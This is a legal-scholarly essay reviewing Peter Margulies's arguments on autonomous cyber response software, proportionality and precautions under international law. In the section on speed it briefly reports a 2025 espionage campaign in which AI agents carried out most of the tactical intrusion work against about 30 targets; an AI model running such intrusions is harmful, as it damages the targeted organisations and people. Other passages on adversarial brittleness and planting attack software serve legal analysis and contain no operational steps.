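# Peter Margulies on autonomous cyber weapons and the need for speed

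## The need for speed and the law it meets

Under international law, a State that suffers an unlawful cyber operation may respond, within limits on the means it uses and the harm it does. Those limits presuppose that someone weighs the situation and then decides. Peter Margulies, who teaches national security law and international law at Roger Williams University, has written about what happens to them when software responds before any person has approved the particular step. Roughly, he would let States use such software and give them some deference on the size of their responses, provided they take precautions against its errors.

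The argument exists in three versions. Margulies's *Autonomous Weapons in the Cyber Domain* (2020) is a draft from April of that year. The journal version, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (2020), is the fullest of the three. It appeared in the US Naval War College's *International Law Studies* and grew out of a project at NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn. In the draft's abstract, Margulies placed the need for speedy responses "in the near future", but in the journal's abstract he described it as already present. The last version is a chapter called "A Moment in Time" in Rain Liivoja and Ann Väljataga's edited volume *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). For the chapter, Margulies cut most of the material on the flaws of AI and on the case law, along with a defence of spying on another State's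 territory. He added that a State should plan before any attack how it would repair the damage its own response might cause.

### Software that picks its own action

Margulies defines an autonomous cyberagent as software that its designers have set up to make and carry out decisions without prior human approval. People still write the software, choose the network it goes into and decide to switch it on, but they don't approve each particular action in advance.

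Taken literally, the definition is too broad because it includes firewalls, which allow or block traffic at the edge of a network without waiting for anyone's approval. Tim McFarland, a legal researcher at the University of Queensland, addresses this in his chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's book. He treats autonomy as a matter of degree and finds that people tend to call a system autonomous when they cannot foresee the exact steps it will take to finish its task. He leaves most firewalls outside the class of systems that regulators care about because they apply a fairly fixed set of rules to each piece of traffic. A tool that a human fires also falls outside that class, because an operator picks the target and the moment, and the program carries out only that one action. Margulies's cyberagent analyzes the state of a network, determines that an attack is under way, then selects a response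 and launches it on someone else's machines.

Stuxnet is the usual example of autonomy in a cyber weapon. This worm, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, was discovered in 2010 after it had infected the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It needed human help to get inside, but then manipulated the plant's systems without instructions from its makers. Iran had to replace the damaged centrifuges. Analysts at the security firm Symantec, whom McFarland quotes, thought the preparation might have taken six months, five to ten core developers, and a replica of the plant's control equipment for testing. Stuxnet's makers put all of its logic into the code because they could not count on an internet connection. Its autonomy had little to do with speed, and it was not a response to an incoming attack.

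In their introduction, Liivoja and Väljataga say that offensive tools of this sort may not be the hardest for lawyers, because advisers can study a single intended use in some detail beforehand. They see more difficulty with defensive software that enters an adversary's networks and has to identify the threat, its source and the best response. Margulies is concerned with these defensive systems, which Liivoja and Väljataga thought were still rather rare in 2021.

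### Three bodies of law, three tests

*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when a State may resort to force, including in self-defence against an armed attack. A cyber operation can count as force if its effects resemble those of a physical strike. The victim State must meet the requirement of necessity before proportionality is considered. Necessity permits force only if no adequate lesser means is reasonably available. Lesser means may be passive, like a firewall, or active, like flooding the attacker's servers with traffic until they temporarily stop responding.

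Margulies argues that when force is necessary, its proportionality depends on two considerations. A reasonable person must be able to see its scale, scope, duration and intensity as tailored to preventing further attacks, and the force will often roughly correspond to the attack that provoked it. Planners must also consider harm to uninvolved States. If Arcadia, the fictional victim State in his examples, answered an armed attack with a missile strike on military sites in the attacker's territory, a third State would generally be unaffected. A cyber strike on servers in the same territory might seriously harm that third State, because its companies may be using those servers.

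*Jus in bello*, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists. Its proportionality rule prohibits attacks in which the civilian harm that planners expect is excessive in light of the military advantage they anticipate. A cyberagent that disables an operating system built for the enemy's armed forces has a lawful target, but the attack is still unlawful if its planners could foresee excessive damage to civilian systems.

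A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, by which a victim State presses the responsible State to obey the law again. It must both serve that purpose and be commensurate with the original wrong in importance, scale and duration. If the attacker breaks into an Arcadian government network, it is probably proportionate for Arcadia to jam one of the attacker's ministry websites until the intrusion stops. Jamming the attacker's hospitals would almost certainly be disproportionate, even if the attacker gave in quickly.

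Margulies makes two sorts of claim about all three bodies of law, and he mostly labels them as *lex lata*, the law as it stands, or *lex ferenda*, the law as an author thinks it should become. He treats the idea that a State can point to its precautions as evidence of due care as *lex lata*. He treats a free-standing duty to take precautions outside armed conflict as *lex ferenda*, though he believes the law is moving that way. His account of the law as it stands relies heavily on *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement by independent experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. The Manual does not bind States. A passage in it is good evidence of what specialists believe the law to be, but it does not show that governments have accepted it.

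### The argument from speed

The case for letting software respond runs through four premises, which Margulies spreads over his introduction, his discussion of self-defence and his conclusion:

1. The damage from a cyber attack can spread in seconds.
2. People cannot assess the attack and answer it in that time, and software can.
3. If the law forbids the fast answer, the State that struck first, unlawfully, keeps its advantage.
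4. States will reject any legal duty with that result.

Margulies concludes that the law must allow a fast response and should control it by some means other than making the victim wait.

The support for the first premise is thin. Margulies cites the Manual on the speed of cyber exchanges, and a competition in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sought machines that could find and patch software flaws within seconds and also find their opponents' weaknesses. According to McFarland, the entrants had to decide without human help which programs to patch, which rival teams to attack and where to use limited resources. This is decent evidence that machines can fight each other at this pace, but weaker evidence that attacks on States typically unfold that way, because a pace of seconds fits the last phase of an attack better than the whole of it. Stuxnet took months to prepare, and a victim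 that watches its networks closely may get some warning during such months.

The second premise looks stronger now than it did in 2020, because AI systems have begun to run much of an intrusion themselves. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese State, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated that the cyber capabilities of AI models double roughly every eight months. A system that could plan and run a campaign for weeks or months against a well-defended network, without continuous supervision, is still a forecast. If the present trend holds and the tests behind it measure the right things, such a system would arrive around 2028 to 2030. This would support Margulies's argument about speed in one respect, because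 an attacker who uses AI agents can move faster than any duty officer, but weaken it in another, because a campaign that lasts for weeks also gives the defender weeks to notice it.

On the third premise, Margulies adds that a victim's slow response encourages other States to break the law too. But how much a fast response would reduce the first mover's advantage depends on the attack. If the harm is complete within seconds, hitting the attacker's network a moment later cannot undo it. It can only discourage another attack, which a response the next day might also do. The premise is strongest when the attack continues or comes in waves, because each minute of delay then adds to the harm.

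The fourth premise is a prediction about governments, and Margulies cites no government's statement to support it. It is still somewhat persuasive, since international law depends heavily on what States will consent to. But every State that might be a victim might also be the target of another State's mistaken retaliation, and a government that considers both risks could prefer a rule with some delay built in. Margulies argues from the victim's position and doesn't work through the risk of mistaken retaliation.

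### Two threats to Arcadia's electricity

Margulies tests the argument on a pair of cases, and they do more for it than the general premises do.

In one scenario, the attacker launches an all-out cyber attack on Arcadia's power grid. Arcadia may not have time for a forensic investigation to find out whether its firewalls have fully blocked the attack, or to consider whether some measure short of force would persuade the attacker to stop. If it waits hours, or even minutes, it could lose its critical infrastructure. Margulies therefore argues that necessity and proportionality should not rigidly require an interval between the attack and the response.

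In the other, Arcadian officials discover that the attacker's agents have sent phishing emails, deceptive messages that carry malware, to staff at a power plant. These staff inspect and maintain the industrial control systems, the computers that run the plant's machinery. Arcadia believes the malware could disable those systems and do serious physical damage, but it has time to order the power company to sweep its network and to warn employees not to open suspicious messages. An immediate use of force would therefore be neither necessary nor proportionate.

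Both attacks threaten physical harm to the electricity supply, but they differ in how much time is left before it happens, which makes the legal line hard for software to apply. In a case between the two, the malware is already inside the plant's network and has begun to probe the controls, but nothing has broken. A cyberagent that classifies this as an all-out attack will use force where the law forbids it. Margulies's examples also stipulate who the attacker is, which Arcadia would have to establish just as fast in a real emergency.

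Conventionally, a State assesses necessity and proportionality after it suffers an attack and before it responds. For the grid case, Margulies would let the State make that assessment in advance, by running a "beta test" of its passive defences and of its active options below the level of force. It would then calibrate its cyberagent to recognise an all-out attack and respond accordingly. He concedes that the Manual's discussion of self-defence may imply that assessment follows attack, but denies that this is the only reading. He thinks international law does not require the victim to wait, since waiting might leave it unable to respond at all.

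This is partly persuasive, since a State can learn beforehand how its firewalls behave under load and how long its backup systems take to start, and it would be odd if the law made it ignore that knowledge. But necessity depends on the circumstances of the particular attack. A firewall may hold despite having failed in rehearsal, or fail against a method the testers never tried. Test results also become outdated. Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist at Tallinn University of Technology, reports in his chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's book that software trained to pick out the alerts analysts should examine loses much of its performance within a few months, because network traffic and attack methods change. And no technical test can establish whether the attacker's government would back down under milder pressure. Arcadia would have to make that judgment about people in advance, perhaps long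 before it knew what the quarrel was about.

### Whether fast defence would be enough

The need for speed is a reason to automate some response to an attack, but doesn't by itself justify automating retaliation. If software can instantly recognise an all-out attack reliably enough to launch force against another State, it can presumably do so reliably enough to disconnect the grid's controls from the outside world or switch to a backup. Necessity favours these defensive measures, since force is lawful only where lesser means are inadequate. The grid case is awkward for Margulies because Arcadia lacks time to find out whether its firewalls have already stopped the attack. If they have, force is unnecessary, but Arcadia's cyberagent may still strike back.

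The evidence from 2021 on how good automated defence can be is mixed. Tammet found that most mitigation still depended on human specialists and was therefore slow. Systems that isolate a breached machine and recover on their own were in research and early deployment in the armed forces of several countries, while banks and similar organisations mainly used software that automatically blocks suspicious outsiders. Such systems mistakenly shut out legitimate users and could shut down something critical. These mistakes mainly harm the State that chose to run the software and those who deal with it, whereas a mistaken counter-attack harms another country, which may regard it as an armed attack and answer in kind.

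Margulies could reply that fast defence will sometimes fall short. Tammet reports a common view in the field that attack is easier to automate than defence, because the defender has to watch for a very wide range of methods. Cutting a grid's controls off from the network might also cause some of the disruption the attacker wanted, and it leaves the attacker free to try again, whereas self-defence may properly aim at preventing further attacks. Where fast defence does fall short, the argument for a fast forcible response survives. But Arcadia would have to show that this was true in its own case, and it could not do so by pointing to the speed of the attack alone.

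## How large a response the law allows

Once Arcadia has identified its attacker, international law limits the size of its response through two tests. The functional test measures the response against its lawful purpose, and the quantitative test measures it against the original wrong.

Margulies would loosen the quantitative test by giving the victim State a margin of appreciation. He takes the term from the European Court of Human Rights, which gives governments some room to adapt rights such as free expression to their own societies. In cyber operations, the margin would excuse a response that goes somewhat beyond the original wrong. Margulies gives no figure for the margin, but speaks of "modest increments". He proposes it for self-defence and countermeasures, but not for the *jus in bello*.

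The margin of appreciation comes from human rights cases, where judges defer to a government's knowledge of its own society. In a dispute between two States, deferring to one disadvantages the other. That may be fair when the other State broke the law first, but for countermeasures Margulies would also let the margin cover modest collateral damage to neutral States, which have done nothing wrong. He is stricter about self-defence, where he regards unintended spillover onto a third State's networks as an unlawful use of force.

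### The damaged defence plant

In Margulies's main example of self-defence, the attacker has broken into the industrial control systems of an Arcadian defence plant and damaged its machinery. Because the damage is physical, he assumes that Arcadia may respond with force. Disabling the control systems of one of the attacker's defence plants would match the original attack. Disabling several plants' systems would exceed it but stay within the margin, as would a brief, targeted power cut or a cyber operation that disabled only the attacker's military. Destroying the attacker's whole power grid would be unlawful unless the attacker had carried out a much broader attack, because it would fail any quantitative test and go beyond what Arcadia reasonably needed to deter further attacks.

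The upper limit is easy to accept, but the strikes on several plants are harder to justify. Marco Roscini (2026), an international lawyer at the University of Westminster, reports in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* that most scholars measure defensive force against its purpose and use the comparison with the original attack only as a clue to whether the State has gone beyond defence. He prefers this view because a strict comparison could deprive a State of its only effective defence. Chris O’Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, also measures force against its purpose, and adds that a State should in principle direct that force at the source of the attack and at connected military targets.

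On this view, the number of plants hardly matters. If the attacker is running its operation from several of them, Arcadia may disable them all without needing any margin. If the plants make tank parts and had nothing to do with the intrusion, hitting even one looks like a reprisal, however closely it matches the damage in Arcadia. Margulies's appeal to deterrence doesn't justify such a strike, since Roscini excludes punishment and broad deterrence as aims of self-defence. The margin matters only when Arcadia can't tell how much force will stop the attacks. That may happen often, but Arcadia would then be asking for deference about what it needs, which is more than asking for deference about how its response compares with the attack.

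### Adding small attacks together

A victim State is more likely to face a series of small intrusions than one large attack. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a paper for NATO's cyber defence centre, Marta Stroppa notes that States seem to prefer low-intensity operations, which cost less and are less likely to provoke a full-scale response.

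Margulies would let Arcadia add such attacks together if data or intelligence showed they were related. In his example, the attacker sends sensitive government agencies a series of phishing emails containing malware that could have caused physical damage if it had entered their networks. Arcadia could respond with force equal to the total plus a reasonable increment. If six intrusions had each wrecked one generator, for instance, Arcadia might disable six of the attacker's generators and perhaps one more. Margulies wants the increment because effects in connected networks are hard to control. A State that had to match the exact total would aim below it for fear of overshooting, and the attacker would keep an advantage.

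Adding attacks together has respectable support. Roberto Ago, a rapporteur for the United Nations' International Law Commission, wrote that a State under successive attacks may respond with a single, much larger action to end them. France and Singapore have accepted the idea for cyber attacks, according to Stroppa. But O'Meara finds that it isn't clearly established law, and Margulies acknowledges that some authorities would require the attacks to be escalating.

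The increment has less support. Ago justified the larger action by its purpose of ending the series, rather than by adding up the harm. The phishing example is also a poor fit for adding up harm, because the malware never got in and Arcadia would be counting harm that it only might have suffered. Force must still be necessary. Margulies denies that it was necessary in the case of the power plant's phishing emails, so Arcadia would have to show why defensive measures were no longer enough against a series.

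In *Oil Platforms* (2003), a case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice judged American strikes as part of the larger operation to which they belonged. If Arcadia adds up the attacks it has suffered, it should expect others to add up its responses too, including any that its software launched earlier in the campaign.

### An airline dispute and a diverted river

Margulies relies on a 1978 precedent for countermeasures. A 1946 agreement and a 1960 exchange of notes allowed American airlines to fly from the west coast of the United States to Paris via London. Pan American announced that it would resume this service, with passengers changing to a smaller plane in London. France objected that the agreement prohibited the change of plane, according to IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016), a summary from an institute at New York University. France refused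 to allow the flights, and the United States threatened to bar Air France from its Paris–Los Angeles route. France then let the American flights continue until arbitrators had ruled.

The arbitrators decided the case on 9 December 1978, and the text is in the United Nations' *Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978). Margulies reports that they held the American threat was not "clearly disproportionate", although it covered every Air France flight on the route and France had objected only to the smaller planes. They also said that judging the proportionality of countermeasures "is not an easy task and can at best be accomplished by approximation".

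Margulies derives the margin from the word "approximation". He reasons that a response clearly smaller than the wrong would be lawful anyway, so the word makes sense only if the law also accepts some larger responses. He adds the practical argument he uses for small attacks, that a State required to match the wrong exactly would aim below it and often respond too weakly to change the other State's behaviour.

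Margulies also argues that a countermeasure should not damage an interest much more important than the one the original wrong damaged. In the airline dispute, both sides interfered with commercial flights. If the United States had disrupted French law enforcement or financial networks instead, it would arguably have gone too far.

Margulies finds a similar limit in the International Court's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment (1997). Hungary had refused to carry out a treaty with Czechoslovakia on damming the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The Court held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its "equitable and reasonable share" of the Danube's resources and had continuing effects on the region's ecology. Margulies suggests that the unequal importance of the two States' interests may have contributed to the result, since Czechoslovakia's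 were mainly financial and Hungary stood to lose its rights in the river. Czechoslovakia was also responding to another State's refusal to honour an agreement, but nothing in his account suggests that the Court deferred to it for that reason. The two cases are consistent if deference covers small differences between similar interests, but they don't establish a general rule of deference to whichever State was wronged first.

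### Taking a network offline

Margulies applies these limits to an American operation during the 2018 congressional elections. US cyber forces reportedly cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that Americans blamed for online election interference. He assumes for the sake of argument that Russia was spreading false information to undermine the legitimacy of the results, and concludes that the operation was clearly not out of proportion to the importance of election integrity.

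This is hard to dispute if the organisation's conduct was legally attributable to Russia. Margulies calls it a government unit, but it was formally a private company, so that attribution needs evidence. In any case, the operation doesn't show how wide the margin is, because taking one organisation offline for a short time was less serious than interfering with a national election and would have been proportionate even under a strict comparison.

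The reported method was a denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with traffic. It destroys no data or equipment, and the network works again when the flood stops. This fits the International Law Commission's articles on State responsibility, which require countermeasures to be temporary and, where possible, to let the State taking them resume its own obligations later. But a State with enough hijacked computers can keep such an attack going for months, and Margulies thinks that at some point the disruption becomes permanent. Even a short attack can do irreversible harm. If it spreads to a financial network, investors may be unable to sell while prices fall, and they don't get their money back when the connection returns.

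Margulies treats duration and reversibility as parts of proportionality, which is partly his own interpretation. The Commission's articles deal with duration separately, and in the Danube case the Court expressly declined to decide whether countermeasures must be reversible. Duration may be the easiest of these limits to build into a cyberagent, because its designers can give an attack a fixed end time. Making the software stop as soon as the responsible State complies is harder, because someone has to recognise compliance. Stroppa doubts that present agents can decide when to suspend or end a countermeasure.

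### How much "approximation" can support

The arbitrators' remark may mean only that proportionality is hard to measure. That difficulty wouldn't entitle a State to exceed a proportionate response, since an imprecise measurement can be wrong in either direction. Much would then depend on who has the burden of proof. If the State complaining of a countermeasure has to prove that it was excessive, doubt favors the victim State that took it, and the result is much like Margulies's margin. If the victim State has to justify its conduct, doubt counts against it.

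The phrase "clearly disproportionate" is better evidence for Margulies, because arbitrators who condemn only clear excess will allow doubtful cases. But the American threat may not have exceeded the French wrong. The International Law Commission's commentary, which he cites, counts "the importance of the issue of principle involved" as part of the injury, and a dispute over what airlines may do under an international agreement can matter well beyond one route. If the arbitrators gave weight to that principle, they could have found the response roughly proportionate to the wrong without deferring to anyone.

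Margulies's practical argument also leaves out the risk of escalation. He worries that victim States will respond too weakly, but States often disagree about which of them is the victim. If two States retaliate in turn, and each response is a fifth larger than the act it answers, the fourth response will be about twice as large as the original act. The law gives no right to retaliate against a lawful countermeasure, but that restrains the two States only if they agree on which countermeasure was lawful. Autonomous software on both sides could carry out all four responses before any official had looked at the first.

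### "Strict and objective"

Even if the airline case supports a margin for countermeasures, it does not follow that the same margin applies to armed force, and the International Court has been stricter about force. In *Oil Platforms*, as Roscini recalls, it called the requirement that defensive measures be necessary "strict and objective, leaving no room for any 'measure of discretion'". The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms, and the Court required it to show that they were legitimate military targets. Doubt on such a point therefore counts against the State that used force in self-defence.

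Read narrowly, the passage concerns only whether a State needed to use force, not how much it could use, so Margulies could accept it in full and still claim some latitude over scale. But necessity and scale are difficult to separate. David Kretzmer, whom Roscini quotes, regards proportionality in self-defence as "purely a question of whether the force was necessary" for a legitimate defensive end. If he is right, the passage governs scale as well. O'Meara cites the passage as authority for objective review of both necessity and proportionality, while accepting that the victim State makes the first assessment from its own perspective. The defence plant example also links necessity to scale, since the margin matters there only when Arcadia is unsure how much force it needs.

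In the same judgment, the Court considered the scale of the American response. A mine laid by an unidentified party had severely damaged one American warship, without sinking it or killing anyone. American forces responded by destroying two Iranian frigates and a number of other naval vessels and aircraft, and the Court held that this operation could not count as proportionate self-defence. Because the disparity was so large, the ruling leaves open whether a response may exceed the original attack by a modest margin.

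Margulies writes that a victim State "is entitled to" deference when it responds to a series of small attacks. The law arguably already gives some deference for countermeasures. Legal authorities are mostly against it for defensive force, so his claim there is better understood as a proposal to change the law.

### Judgements that software makes badly

Roscini doubts that programmers can translate these tests into code. Unlike a speed limit, reasonableness and excess depend heavily on context, and applying them means weighing unlike things, such as the need to repel an attack and the effects of the response. Roscini notes that the difficulty shrinks if proportionality is quantitative, because the software would then mainly compare two amounts of damage. Someone would still have to decide how to compare different kinds of damage, such as hours without electricity and a wrecked machine. The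 quantitative reading would suit Margulies's margin, but most scholars reject it for self-defence.

The objection about code is weaker than it used to be, because current AI models can apply a word like "reasonable" to a set of facts without anyone writing a rule for it. But they may not apply it well. Roscini points out that there have been relatively few armed attacks since 1945, in very different circumstances, which leaves little to train or test software on.

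Margulies concedes that autonomous agents lack contextual judgement. One of his examples is a medical model that rated pneumonia patients as low-risk if they also had asthma. Those patients had done well in the data only because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A cyberagent learning from past intrusions could similarly treat a dangerous kind as harmless because defenders had always dealt with it promptly.

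Errors about who attacked are more serious, and leeway over the size of a response can't excuse them, because even a proportionate response is unlawful if it is directed at the wrong State. Stroppa accepts that software can help trace an attack to a particular computer, but argues that holding a State legally responsible takes human judgement and evidence that may lie outside any network. Attackers can also falsify their traces. O'Meara argues that a victim State may not use force at all unless it can positively identify the attacker, which is a problem for any automated defence that is more than passive. Margulies warns that an agent might attribute an intrusion to Iran because its data associate Iran with cyber threats, when the intrusion came from China, Russia or a criminal group.

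Even when a State has identified the right attacker, it may not know the nature and scale of the attack when it responds. O'Meara advises defenders to keep their first operations limited until they understand the full threat, whereas Margulies would give them extra latitude when they know least. However, he would let a State claim this deference only if it had taken feasible precautions against its software's errors.

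## The precautions a State must take in return

Margulies bases the condition for this deference on the law of armed conflict. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a State planning an attack to take all feasible steps to reduce harm to civilians. On his reading, a feasible step must be practicable, not merely possible. Commanders may consider what they can afford, what the technology can do, and tactical concerns such as saving a weapon for later or keeping its workings secret. More steps become feasible as rare technology becomes cheap and widely known.

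Article 57 doesn't cover self-defence or countermeasures. Margulies argues that both still imply a duty to take precautions, because both require proportionality and because a careless response can easily spread through connected networks to States that did nothing wrong. His claim has two versions. The first, which he labels *lex ferenda*, is a free-standing duty, so a State that skipped a feasible precaution would break the law even if its response were proportionate. The second, which he labels *lex lata*, treats precautions as evidence that a State accused of an excessive response can cite to show that it took due care and that any extra damage was not intentional or even negligent.

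A State can reasonably cite the care it took, but what this proves depends on the body of law. In armed conflict, proportionality concerns the harm that planners expected, so a careful map of the target network is directly relevant. A countermeasure, however, must be commensurate with the original wrong, so a record of care may show only that the excess was an accident. Margulies closes this gap with the margin of appreciation. He goes further when he calls the precautions "presumptive evidence of proportionality", because the other State must then disprove the presumption. Conversely, if Arcadia can't scout a network beforehand and can't be reasonably certain that its cyberagent will be precise enough, using the agent anyway is a reason to infer a breach.

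### Needless harm and disproportionate harm

On the free-standing duty, Margulies imagines a countermeasure that inconveniences civilians. A feasible technical step would halve the inconvenience and achieve the same benefit. If the State doesn't take that step, he thinks it reasonable to call the extra inconvenience "excessive".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Arcadia plans to jam one of the attacker's ministry websites and expects the flood of traffic to deprive civilians of 10,000 hours of internet access. If a filter that Arcadia already owns would cut this to 5,000 hours and jam the website just as well, the other 5,000 hours of lost access would be avoidable.

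That loss is needless, but it may not be disproportionate. Even the unfiltered response does less harm than the attacker's original intrusion if the intrusion cost Arcadian civilians 12,000 hours, while even the filtered response is far too large if it cost them 1,000. The quantitative test compares a response with the original wrong, whereas the half-X argument compares it with another response the State could have chosen. Additional Protocol I also puts proportionality in Article 51 and precautions in Article 57, which would be odd if the duty of proportionality already included precaution.

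The argument is stronger under the functional test, because the extra 5,000 hours do nothing to make the attacker obey the law. But it assumes that the precaution imposes almost no burden, and Margulies seems most confident in the argument when that is true. If the filter takes two hours to set up while the intrusion continues, the two options no longer bring the same benefit. Someone then has to weigh the harm to civilians against the delay, which is damaging enough that Arcadia uses a cyberagent to avoid it.

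Margulies's legal support for the free-standing duty is mixed. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* advises against cyber operations that unnecessarily inconvenience civilians or neutrals, even when those operations fall below the level of force. Margulies reports that the commentator Gary Brown and Michael Schmitt, the general editor of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, both regard this as American policy rather than law. Schmitt himself advises States to avoid operations whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the benefit, but he explicitly presents this as policy too. Margulies answers that the Department stated its duty without qualification and that his analysis gives the duty further support. That may be a good reason for States to adopt the rule, but it doesn't show that they have done so.

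*Tallinn Manual 2.0* gives Margulies more support. Its experts say a State should use "considerable care" over countermeasures and first make a full assessment, including mapping the target system and reviewing intelligence. But Margulies concedes that the experts may have been thinking only of the evidence of proportionality.

### Spying before the attack

Margulies proposes four precautions: reconnaissance, coordination, repair and review. He wants a State to map its rivals' networks before an attack, since it may have no time to investigate afterwards. This reconnaissance is meant to reduce bias, such as a readiness to blame Iran for other attackers' intrusions.

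In Margulies's main example, Arcadia plants software in a rival's government networks to observe them and trains it to react to particular inputs. When the rival begins an attack on Arcadia, the software recognises the source and launches attacks of corresponding scale, scope, duration and importance. Without the software, Arcadia might have blamed a third State, so Margulies regards planting it as a necessary precaution wherever feasible. If the rival finds and removes it, Arcadia must plant the next generation, again if feasible.

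The example is somewhat persuasive. Haataja, in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, points out that States generally know the foreseeable effects of an offensive operation in advance and can design the software to be lawful. Automatic "hack-backs" are harder to make lawful because the software itself must make complex legal and factual assessments. After long observation, Arcadia would already know which servers run which services, so its response would be more like a planned operation.

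The planted software would help less with attribution. If criminals hijacked the rival's servers, the software would detect an attack starting there and might still attribute the attack to the rival's government. To rule out other suspects, Arcadia would need software in their networks as well. The software must also identify the operation as an internationally wrongful act, which Stroppa thinks autonomous systems currently can't do.

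The example also fits poorly with Margulies's defence of espionage. He calls espionage an international public good because it spreads knowledge of each State's capabilities and makes responses more accurate, but he limits this to spying that "merely involves exfiltration of data", meaning copying data out. Arcadia's software can also attack. The rival has done nothing wrong yet when Arcadia plants it, so Arcadia can't justify planting it as self-defence or a countermeasure.

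Margulies could reply that planting the software and using it are separate acts. Dormant code does no damage, and Arcadia would activate it only once the law allowed a response. But a rival that discovers the code can't easily tell whether Arcadia meant it for an accurate reply or for a first strike. The same duty would bind the rival, so each State would have to keep attack software inside the other's government networks, where a single misreading could start an exchange of attacks. Arcadia could avoid part of this problem by planting software that only observes and keeping its attack tools at home, though it would probably respond a little more slowly.

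Even software that only observes may be unlawful, depending on whether respect for sovereignty is a rule in its own right. Margulies describes a dispute among lawyers on this point. Schmitt and Liis Vihul suggest that it is a rule, which a State can break by intruding on another's territory even without using force. Gary Corn and Robert Taylor regard sovereignty as a principle behind other rules, and don't think it bars intrusions too fleeting or marginal to count as force. Jeremy Wright, then the UK's attorney general, also denied in 2018 that there was such a specific rule. Eric Talbot Jensen takes a middle position, that the answer depends on the domain and on States' practical needs. If sovereignty is a rule, planting the software might itself be a wrong, and the rival could take countermeasures against Arcadia before Arcadia had attacked anyone.

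Margulies takes no position on that dispute, but his argument depends on one when Arcadia can reach the network only by sending a person into the rival's territory with a thumb drive. The Tallinn experts reached no definite conclusion on whether this would violate sovereignty. Margulies would treat it as clearly lawful, and even obligatory if it is feasible and no other reconnaissance would suffice. His case rests mainly on the usefulness of spying, which is an argument for changing the law. The duty would also be odd, because the rival is among the States that the precaution protects and would surely prefer to go without it.

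Margulies also mentions reconnaissance using honeypots, decoy files that a State places in its own network to attract intruders and learn their methods. Arcadia would learn less about the layout of a rival's network this way, but it wouldn't have to enter that network.

### Several methods instead of one

Coordination is meant to address brittleness, the tendency of a small change in the input to cause a large error. In one experiment Margulies describes, a few white specks on a photograph of a stop sign led a neural network, a kind of machine-learning model, to classify it as a yield sign. He attributes such errors to models' limited ability to account for context, and his pneumonia case shows how hard they are to notice. Researchers had to compare that model's outputs with its inputs to discover that it had misjudged patients with asthma. They could then correct it with more data, but Margulies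 doubts that anyone can predict all such gaps in advance.

Margulies would therefore have several methods check one another. One technique, ensemble learning, combines many predictions that are each somewhat better than chance into a stronger one. He cites the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. A single sensor exaggerated the risk of a stall, the software responded by pushing the nose down, and two planes crashed. Margulies argues that additional sensors would have shown that the evidence for a stall was ambiguous.

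In the planted-software example, the rival suspects that foreign software is present, so it alters unused parts of its own code to confuse that software. One of Arcadia's methods might then fail to distinguish a government network from a civilian one. Fooling two different methods is harder, especially if Arcadia has trained one of them to look for this kind of deception.

How much this helps depends on whether the methods make different mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three methods each misidentify a network one time in ten, and Arcadia follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in a hundred. If all three learned from the same faulty data and fail on the same cases, the majority is still wrong ten times in a hundred. A second pneumonia model trained on the same hospital records would probably have made the same mistake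 about asthma. Arcadia also needs a rule for when the methods disagree, which Margulies doesn't supply. The cautious rule is not to respond, but then an attacker can prevent a response by confusing one method.

Extra checks take time, but Margulies argues that autonomous agents work quickly, that computing power keeps growing, and that any loss of speed will be minor and temporary. This is convincing if the checks only require more computation, but less so if an independent check needs new evidence, such as intelligence from outside the network, because faster processors won't make that evidence arrive sooner.

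### Patches for the damage

Repair deals with errors that the other precautions fail to prevent. Suppose Arcadia's software responds to an intrusion but also disables programs in a third State. Margulies would require Arcadia, where feasible, to supply a patch that gets those programs working again. In his example, Arcadia also promptly accepts responsibility. The patch reduces the harm that counts towards proportionality but doesn't eliminate it, because the third State may have suffered losses before the patch took effect.

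Margulies acknowledges that the United States might be wary of giving patches to adversaries such as Russia or China. He suggests an intermediary modelled on the International Committee of the Red Cross. He also argues that secrecy matters less once a State has used a software flaw, since such flaws don't stay useful for long.

The conflict between repair and reconnaissance is more serious than that reply implies. If the software Arcadia has planted in several rivals' networks relies on the same flaw to stay there, a patch for the third State could soon spread to those rivals and shut Arcadia out of all their networks. Arcadia would then have a strong reason to call the patch infeasible, and the definition of feasibility would support that claim because it allows a State to preserve its weapons for later.

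In a footnote, Margulies describes repair as the least practicable of the four precautions and the furthest from existing law. As a fallback, he suggests that reconnaissance, coordination and review might be enough to earn the margin of appreciation. This fallback makes the proposal easier for governments to accept, but it would leave neutral States worse off, because repair is the only precaution that directly helps a State whose networks Arcadia has already damaged.

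### Finding out what went wrong

Review is meant to address the opacity of neural networks, which weigh so many variables that nobody can easily put their reasons into words. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires States to review new weapons before use, but Margulies considers this too limited. A weapon passes if it has some lawful use, a cyber tool may not count as a weapon, and the article doesn't apply to countermeasures.

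Margulies would add a review after things go wrong. Suppose Arcadia's planted software responds to a real intrusion but strikes civilian networks. Reviewers would run counterfactual tests, varying the inputs to see which changes alter the software's choice. If it gave one variable too much weight, its designers would retrain it. They might also build a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices that reproduces the software's outputs in a form people can follow. He wants the reviewers to be independent of the chain of command and to include civilian engineers where the armed forces lack the expertise. The reviewers could ask whether Arcadia should use such software at all, and Arcadia would have to act on their findings.

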